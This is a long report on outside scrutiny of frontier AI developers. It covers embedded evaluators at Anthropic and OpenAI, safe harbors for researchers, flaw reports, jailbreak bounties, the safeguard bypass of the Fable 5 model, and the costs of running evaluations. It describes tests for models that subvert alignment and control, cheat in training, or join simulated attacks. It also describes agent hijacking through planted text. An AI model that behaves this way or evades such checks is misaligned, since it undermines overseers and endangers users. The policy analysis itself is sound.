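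To assess monitoring, evaluators would check whether it covers the agent activity that matters, then follow an alert to find out who reads it and what happens next. For security controls, they would test whether an agent could get computing power or data that its task doesn't require. For alignment, they would test checkpoints during training, look through a random sample of training exercises for any that reward cheating, and ask researchers whether their current methods will still work in three, six and twelve months.

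A developer's own alignment tests can miss severe misalignment. Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect it in a model called Hacker-Opus, even though the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Outside evaluators could miss it too, but they would probably not use exactly the same tests.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to combine all the sources of information so they can check one against another. With direct access to a monitoring system, an evaluator can try to get past it instead of relying on a description. These attempts can set off false alarms or disrupt real work, so the developer may need to label the evaluator's traffic. In interviews, evaluators can learn things nobody has written down, including where staff see gaps. The developer should give evaluators whatever else they ask for unless it has a specific reason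 to refuse, and should tell them that reason.

The case for continuous assessment is that developers constantly retrain their models and change what the models can access. A review done in March may not describe the system in use by June, and evaluators who have left can't check whether a fix worked. This argument is sensible, but it rests on reasoning and on comparisons with other industries. Of the two embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues could draw on, one lasted three weeks and the other six days.

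The paper also argues that having evaluators work on site can be safer than giving them remote access. Thieves can steal remote-access credentials, whereas on site the developer controls the computers and the rooms. European Central Bank inspectors work in much the same way, with a lockable office at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems. But an evaluator on site may overhear things unrelated to the assessment and could later take that knowledge to a competitor. The paper suggests a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor, similar to the year that some senior American bank examiners must wait before taking a job at a bank they supervised.

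Legal exposure is harder to deal with. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. A developer that invites evaluators in may likewise create records that a court can later demand. Developers that refuse evaluators avoid creating such records, so in a voluntary system the most open companies carry the most legal risk, which may discourage others from letting evaluators in.

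Charnock and colleagues mention one remedy, an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. The clause would probably persuade more companies to take part, but it has the same flaw as the silent exit in METR's pilot. A company has the strongest reason to leave when the findings are worst, which is also when the public most needs to hear them. Their recommendation of detailed quarterly reports would mean little if developers could use such a clause freely.

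Embedded work also leaves fewer evaluators to test other companies' models. Few organisations are qualified to do it, and their staff can spend months inside one company.

### The September promises

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic was committing to this whether or not other developers did.

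On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Later that month OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, and its requirements included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

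The White House accord of 29 September was a looser commitment, at least as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without letting anyone into its offices.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the day after the accord, was enthusiastic about the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

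### What Anthropic and OpenAI delivered

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic can require redactions. In November, Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has had early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

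OpenAI's programme has more evaluators and narrower assignments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo has the largest assignment with published dates and staff numbers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out the terms under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods used to keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. They will check whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

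METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and records from the company's monitors, and it sets its own priorities within this run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a further test of the monitors.

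Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. Its staff will get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, along with raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make the limits of this assessment easier to judge than those of most assessments.

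Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn less from an assessment written mainly for the company that commissioned it.

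### Measured against the evaluators' own terms

Six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make such arrangements credible. More than 100 people signed this open letter, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations. They set five conditions:

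1. Evaluators are independent of the company and keep editorial control.
2. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The redaction process has a time limit and protects only critical interests such as security and privacy.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings.
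5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI falls furthest short on access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. They can't publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

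Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. A rule that routes unplanned conversations through the company is likely to discourage the employees who have the most to tell evaluators.

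OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

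Even if all of this is true, the programme gives evaluators far more than a test before release would, but it isn't what Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and approves of the choice of evaluators, but points out that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic's arrangement with METR sounds closer to the fifth condition, though "employee-like" is Anthropic's own description.

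Neither company meets the condition on publication. Both can redact more than the signatories would allow, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction undercuts much of the reason for embedding evaluators, which was to examine models the public can't yet use. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the company's overseers on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

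Both companies do better at involving several organisations. At OpenAI, Apollo and METR will both look for misaligned behaviour that arises in training, so readers may be able to compare their conclusions on at least one subject.

Evaluators are hard to protect from retaliation while the arrangement is voluntary. Gyges argues that Amodei's comparison of METR with bank supervisors is misleading because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The evaluators at OpenAI are in a similar position. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who come in and decides each request for more access, and the fuller assessment planned for 2027 needs its agreement.

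## Uninvited testing, flaw reports and bug bounties

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work there with the companies' permission. Many other researchers test AI models without any agreement, using an ordinary customer account or downloading a model whose weights are public, and publish what they find. Nobody can redact their reports. But they can't start until the model is released to the public, and the developer can cut off their access unless they have downloaded the model.

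### What an uninvited tester risks

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, and its terms of service make that list binding. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will produce hate speech has to ask it for some, which the policy forbids. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the terms OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others wrote to stop misuse also ruled out much of this research. The companies often welcomed independent research in their documents but did not make clear when a test would break the rules.

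The most immediate risk is a ban. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly locked out an artist, without warning or explanation, who had reported that its model had a "visual plagiarism problem". Bans without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and some companies also block the researcher's credit card and email address, which makes it hard to open a new account. An academic may need the same account for all her other work.

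Longpre and colleagues report that, because of this fear, some researchers wait to see what others get away with, and some pick milder faults or show their most sensitive findings only to close contacts. The evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, who have an interest in better protection. It also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it may understate the problem.

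A developer can also interfere with testing without banning anyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic covertly limited Claude Fable 5's usefulness for AI research when it released the model in June 2026, then reversed the policy about a day later after researchers and developers objected. A tester who didn't know about the limit could have published a score that partly measured Anthropic's policy.

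In the United States, researchers also risk being sued under two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access it allowed. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have faced claims under the first law. In its copyright dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. These examples involve older security work and a newspaper that was suing OpenAI, so an AI safety researcher seems more likely to be banned than sued. But a university or small nonprofit may still not want to risk a lawsuit that tests how these laws apply to its research.

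The copyright risk shrank in October 2024. Researchers had asked the US Copyright Office to exempt "trustworthiness" research on AI, which includes tests for biased or sexually explicit output. The Office refused because it considered such research outside the scope of section 1201 of the DMCA, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Office, attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their platforms, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

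The Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls the decision a partial win. The Copyright Office stated that some common practices do not in themselves violate section 1201, including using prompts that get past a model's guardrails and opening a new account after a ban. A researcher who receives a legal threat over either practice could cite that statement. But a clarification is weaker than an exemption, and breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. The decision also does not change the computer-access law or the terms of service. The Office reconsiders exemptions every three years. It opened the current round in June 2026 and issued a notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October.

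Prosecutors have gone further than legislators. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the computer-access law for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty company HackerOne, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A test for racial bias, for example, is not obviously security research. The policy also binds only prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

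### Two kinds of safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. Longpre and colleagues propose one safe harbor against lawsuits and another against account bans, because a researcher who is protected from lawsuits can still lose her account.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to bring copyright claims over the research and to treat it as authorised under the computer-access law. It also waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company takes steps to make it known that she acted in good faith. The most important condition, according to the paper, is that the company can't be the only judge of good faith.

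Under the technical safe harbor, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It offers an access programme with independent and timely review, gives suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal, and restores accounts that it closed by mistake. It also promises not to limit research just because the results might hurt the company.

In return, the researcher must test only the systems the rules cover, avoid harming users, and report faults promptly. She must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she comes across other people's private data, she must stop, report it and delete her copies.

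Both promises would go beyond older safe harbors for security research by covering every kind of output that the usage policy bans. Neither would protect researchers from criminal law. Knowingly generating some images is illegal whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue their own guidance or protections.

One objection is that people with bad intentions would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, which an investigation can establish afterwards. Someone who used a model's answers to hurt people, or who published a dangerous method early, would have broken the rules and lost the protection. This reply is convincing for lawsuits, because courts already examine conduct after the fact.

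It works less well for accounts. A developer monitoring its accounts has to decide within moments whether the person asking about a virus is a virologist testing the safeguards. If a review later finds that she wasn't, the model may already have answered. The paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable credentials and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for independent research on Meta's social media data. But the paper concedes that a developer could choose only a few friendly partners, and researchers would then face much the same gatekeeping as before.

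The alternative is an appeal after a ban. This demand seems easier to defend, because the developer can still block a suspicious account at once and only has to correct its mistakes. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

### What companies promise in 2026

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the wording left some doubt about what was covered. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

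In 2026 HackerOne published an *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that any company can adopt. It covers good-faith testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it extends well beyond security. A company that adopts it can display a banner on its HackerOne profile. Anthropic runs a bounty through HackerOne, but the AI safe harbor field is blank in the May 2026 record of its policy. The policy contains Anthropic's own promise instead.

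| | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's statement | Anthropic's bounty policy, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by the company | None over good-faith research | None over good-faith research | None over good-faith research |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Defines good faith but names no judge | Anthropic, "in our sole determination" |
| Terms of service | Waived for the research | Waived on a limited basis | No waiver |
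| Faults in a model's behaviour | Covered | Covered | Outside the bounty, with a separate email address for reports |
| Bans | Appeal and reinstatement | No promise | No promise |
| Lawsuits by others | Company makes the researcher's good faith known | Same, on request | No promise |

Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows its guidelines. But its 2026 policy still reserves "final and sole discretion" over the question, wording that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. Someone who reports a weakness in Anthropic's servers can be fairly confident that the company won't sue. The promise not to sue gives less assurance to someone who gets Claude to produce forbidden material, because it covers research done in accordance with a policy that puts such findings out of scope.

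OpenAI's current page on reporting vulnerabilities contains no safe harbor and refers readers to the rules of its bounty programme. Even HackerOne's statement, the broadest of the published texts, does not protect anyone's account. The technical half of the 2024 proposal has progressed much less than the legal half.

### Researcher access programmes

Researchers who don't want to risk a ban can ask for permission. Four of the seven companies in the 2024 survey (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere) had a researcher access programme. Some offer subsidised credits, and some give researchers more than ordinary customers get.

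The procedure starts with an application, and the company alone decides whom to accept. Longpre and colleagues report that programmes often did not tell applicants they had been rejected. They also describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of acceptance. Some of this may reflect a backlog, since companies had assigned few staff to the task.

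OpenAI also runs a network of outside experts, whom it vets through applications. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI commissions each piece of work and chooses which members to offer it to. Members test on OpenAI's behalf, so joining doesn't give an academic a standing right to test whatever she likes.

The deepest access has gone to a few individuals. Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research employee-level access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). Anthropic also has a fellowship programme and supplies many mentors to MATS, a research seminar for people entering the field. OpenAI instead sold a fine-tuning service that any customer could use, which required less mutual trust and reached many more people.

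Publication terms depend on the channel. Applicants to OpenAI's bounty for biological safeguards must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In its bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but tells them not to disclose even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. It sets no deadline for giving that permission, whereas security researchers customarily wait about 90 days before disclosing a flaw. Under standard terms of service, the developer can also end a researcher's access without giving a reason.

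Longpre and colleagues proposed that outsiders decide which researchers get access, and that the criteria and outcomes be published. They suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American government programme through which developers already donate computing credits. A researcher who had criticised a company could then apply for access without having to ask that company.

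### Models anyone can download

A researcher can test an open-weight model without an account. She downloads the weights, runs the model on her own computers and asks it whatever she likes, and the developer cannot see her doing it. This is one reason academics did so much of their early safety testing on Meta's Llama 2.

She also gets white-box access, which outside evaluators have rarely had to closed models, and can sometimes compare the model with the version from before safety training. Her copy also stays the same, whereas a company can change or retire a closed model halfway through a study, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. In a closed product, a refusal might come from the model, a separate filter or the app, but with a downloaded model the tester knows which parts she is running.

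Testing an open model still depends partly on the developer's permission, because the model comes with a licence. Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if she used the model's outputs in litigation over intellectual property. Meta also reserved the right to revoke access to the model if it decided a researcher had acted in bad faith. Meta can't delete the model from the researcher's computer, but her university's lawyers may still care about the licence.

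The larger limit is that open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu with releasing the weights of their frontier models. Google and xAI had released only weaker models, and the institute listed no released weights for Anthropic. Researchers can use an open model to develop a method or study a fault that many models share, but not to find out whether the best closed model has an ability that no open model has. They also can't use it to test the filters around a closed model, which are often separate AI systems that the developer keeps on its own servers.

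### A flaw report from discovery to fix

A flaw report is a structured notice to a developer, and often to others affected, of a fault found in an AI system. The reporter typically describes a single fault, gives steps for reproducing it, and confirms that she has checked it herself, as in Anthropic's bounty rules. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, investigate, and fix what it can. If several people report the same fault, only the first gets paid.

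In June 2026 a report of this kind contributed to the withdrawal of a leading model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Before the release, American and British government testers, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

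Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It says the government's letter gave no details of the fault and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic does not explain in either of its public accounts how the report reached the government.

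The next step was to reproduce the fault. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that its filters had been blocking as a precaution.

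Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. In an Atlantic interview quoted by Willison (2026), she described the result as "the model working as intended". She said Anthropic was not paying her, though it had chosen whom to ask.

Anthropic fixed the fault anyway by training a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline.

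Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. The case is unusual because Amazon is a partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. A graduate student with the same finding would probably have struggled to get this much attention from either the company or the government.

Disputes over findings published without a formal report are harder to settle. If there is no record that a neutral party can reproduce, readers have to choose whom to believe. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users had got around the model's restriction within days. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined one researcher's published examples and said that some had not come from Fable 5, while the rest contained only general information that was already public.

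The industry also had no agreed way to rate the seriousness of such a fault. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score four things:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
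- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it

A fault whose first score is zero gets zero overall. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the first score would presumably have been zero, yet the government thought the finding serious enough to take the model away from the public. A shared scale won't settle such a dispute unless both sides also agree on who assigns the scores.

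### When several developers have the same fault

The draft scale has no score for how many companies' models a technique works on. A fault's rating falls if rival models can already do the same thing without any special technique. This makes sense for a company deciding what to fix first, but a government worried about the total danger might treat a technique that works on every company's models as more urgent.

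The reporting channels are separate too. Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar faults to other companies. But HackerOne's safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and explicitly does not bind other companies. Someone who finds the same fault in five companies' models must find five places to report it and follow five sets of rules. Even if one company welcomes the report, another might close the researcher's account.

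Ordinary software has a partial solution in the CVE system, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a single identifier. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other faults in a model's behaviour from its CVE policy and directs reports of them to separate channels. Such faults are also hard to catalogue. A software bug usually sits in a particular piece of code, while a jailbreak may work half the time on one version of a model and fail on the next.

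### How bug bounties work

A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for reporting faults that meet set criteria. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that careful developers should pay other people to look for faults because, if their model causes harm, the fault responsible is probably one that their own tests missed.

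Developers' oldest bounty programmes cover ordinary security faults. OpenAI rewarded reports of 409 such faults between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Recent payments averaged about $590, DIGIT reports. Such a programme might pay for a flaw that exposes customers' chats but not for a prompt that gets the model to help with a weapon.

Anthropic and OpenAI have run separate bounties for dangerous outputs, which mostly reward universal jailbreaks. The company picks a set of forbidden questions, and an entrant has to get the model to answer all of them.

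| Bounty | Who can enter | Proof for the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first test of its classifiers | Invited testers | One technique that gets detailed answers to ten questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | The public | One technique that passes eight levels | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invited applicants | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, from September 2025 | Accepted applicants | One prompt that gets answers to ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
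| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April to July 2026 | Accepted applicants | One prompt that gets answers to five biology questions | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | Accepted applicants | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set deliberately narrow criteria. It covered the model in a single desktop app, and a winning prompt had to work in a new conversation without triggering the company's moderation. OpenAI could choose to pay smaller amounts for partial successes. A fixed list of questions makes it easy to decide who has won, but it gives entrants little reason to look for other kinds of faults.

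Companies now mostly choose who can enter their bounties. Anthropic said it made its May 2025 bounty invite-only so that it could respond to entrants promptly. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and relevant experience. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme. Secrecy is easy to justify, since publishing a working technique would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop, but a non-disclosure agreement can also hide how often the safeguards failed. OpenAI's July announcement doesn't mention whether anyone had won the earlier prize.

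OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened to the public in March 2026, covers a wider range of faults. According to OpenAI (2026), it pays for reports of safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Many of these problems involve AI agents. For example, an attacker might plant text that hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak private data. A report of such an attack must show that it works at least half the time. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade a ban. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

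The reproducibility rule keeps out flukes, but it suits conventional software better than AI agents. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet it could harm many people if an attacker tried it on every user of a popular agent.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a serious, consistently reproducible fault submitted with clear recommended fixes. OpenAI rewarded two reports in the program's first few days, paying an average of $500. Three months later, Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, a type of fault that Anthropic's main bounty excludes.

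These programmes leave out much of what academics study. Neither company's standing bounty clearly offers to pay a researcher who finds that a model gives worse medical advice to some groups or often invents legal cases, though such findings are probably important.

### What a bounty result is worth

As with other outside tests, a successful entry proves that a fault exists, but a bounty without a winner is much harder to interpret.

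In Anthropic's first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype classifiers. None of them found a universal jailbreak. For the second test, in February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public, and 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams won a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, another came close, and the other two needed several different techniques.

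The two tests used different questions and different versions of the system, so the second doesn't prove that the first group missed something. But it does show that the first result, months earlier, was not proof that the approach was unbreakable. Anthropic said of Fable 5 that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present and that somebody would likely find a universal jailbreak eventually.

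The effort behind a failed bounty depends partly on the reward. Participants in the first test averaged about 16 hours each. If one of them had won the full $15,000, the prize would have come to roughly $5 for every hour the group worked. This is very cheap testing for the developer, but it gives an expert who can earn a professional fee elsewhere little financial reason to enter, and a criminal with a valuable technique even less reason to hand it over.

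The cost of a successful attack would be more informative. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an outside safety research organisation, ranked four leading models by this measure. It tested them under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Readers can compare these figures between companies, which they can't do with bounties that use different questions and prizes. Each figure is an upper limit, because a more skilled attacker might spend less.

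## Money, computing power and staff

Bug bounties are cheap partly because most entrants work unpaid. Evaluators who run their own tests have to pay for model usage and for people to write the tasks, attempt them for comparison with the model, and interpret the results.

### What a test costs to run

The most detailed public accounts of what agent evaluations cost come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that records the cost of each run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The agents' 21,730 attempts at tasks cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. Developers charge by the token, roughly a fragment of a word, and an agent often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens in one attempt.

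SWE-bench Verified Mini, one of the nine, consists of 50 real software problems. Ndzomga (2026) later tallied HAL's records in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* and found a median cost of $3.26 per problem, or $163 for one agent to attempt all 50. With Claude Opus 4.1 thinking at length, the cost reached $32 per problem, or $1,600 in all. An agent may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a careful tester repeats the whole benchmark. Eight runs would cost about $1,300 at the median price and $12,800 at the highest.

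Kapoor and colleagues mostly paid for one run of each combination in HAL, and cost also limited which combinations they tried. They never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on their web-browsing benchmark because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000. On that benchmark, one agent cost $1,577, while another cost $171 and scored two percentage points higher. A tester could save a lot by picking the right agent, but would have to pay for both to find out which one to pick. The team also threw away one set of results it had already paid for, after discovering that the agent's instructions contained questions from the test.

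By April 2026, HAL had grown to 26,597 attempts and had paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The article estimates that running everything eight times would raise the original $40,000 cost to about $320,000. It also describes Ndzomga's total of about $46,000 for 242 runs as an independent reproduction. But Ndzomga is one of HAL's authors and added up HAL's records, including some later runs, so both totals come from the same project's spending.

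Tests in which an agent does research tend to cost more. Hugging Face gives these figures for one evaluation of one agent:

| Test | What the agent does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles 50 customer service requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers 165 questions that need web searches and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
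| MLE-bench | Enters 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The last two prices assume OpenAI's o1 models from 2024, so a current model could cost a very different amount.

Older tests could also be expensive. The first round of HELM, Stanford's test of language models, cost roughly $100,000 for 30 models in 2022, or about $3,300 per model, compared with about $4,400 for HAL. The bigger change is that costs have become harder to cut. Researchers later reduced HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order, whereas the best general method for agents roughly halves the work.

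Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of tasks. Small sets like this ranked agents well. Even in the hardest comparison, the best small set put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Small sets were much worse at predicting scores. The best one explained 90% of the variation in scores, but as little as 54% when the agents differed from those used to choose the tasks.

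A company choosing which model to buy mostly needs the ranking, but someone testing for danger needs to know whether a model can do a certain thing at all, which its rank doesn't show. The filter also drops tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, and a new dangerous ability would probably show up first on those tasks.

*EarlyEval* (2026) predicts the outcome of an agent's attempt before it finishes, so the attempt can be stopped early. On three benchmarks, this saved many steps while preserving scores and rankings. The method would suit capability tests better than searches for misbehaviour, because evaluators would miss any cheating that would have happened after the stopping point.

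### What people's time adds

The $40,000 spent on HAL does not include wages, and the HAL paper has about 30 authors. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. The team had to build its own system for running tests on hundreds of cloud machines at once.

Human baselines take still more time. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, so it first has to find out how long those tasks take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 170 tasks and estimated their length by timing skilled people who knew the field but had not seen the problem before. For RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering problems, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, or at most 568 hours of work. Each attempt also needed between one and six high-end AI chips.

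These costs rise as models improve. In late 2025, most of the tasks behind METR's time horizon took contractors eight hours or less, and frontier models could already complete many of them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR was therefore building longer tasks. Timing three people on an eight-hour task takes 24 hours of skilled work, while timing them on a two-week task takes 240. Cheaper tokens or a better way of choosing tasks won't reduce those hours. An evaluator could skip the human comparison, but would then have no measure of how hard the model's completed tasks were.

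Security also takes up staff time. METR (2026) limits information about an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, so it can't simply move a free colleague onto a test that is running late.

### Small teams and expensive people

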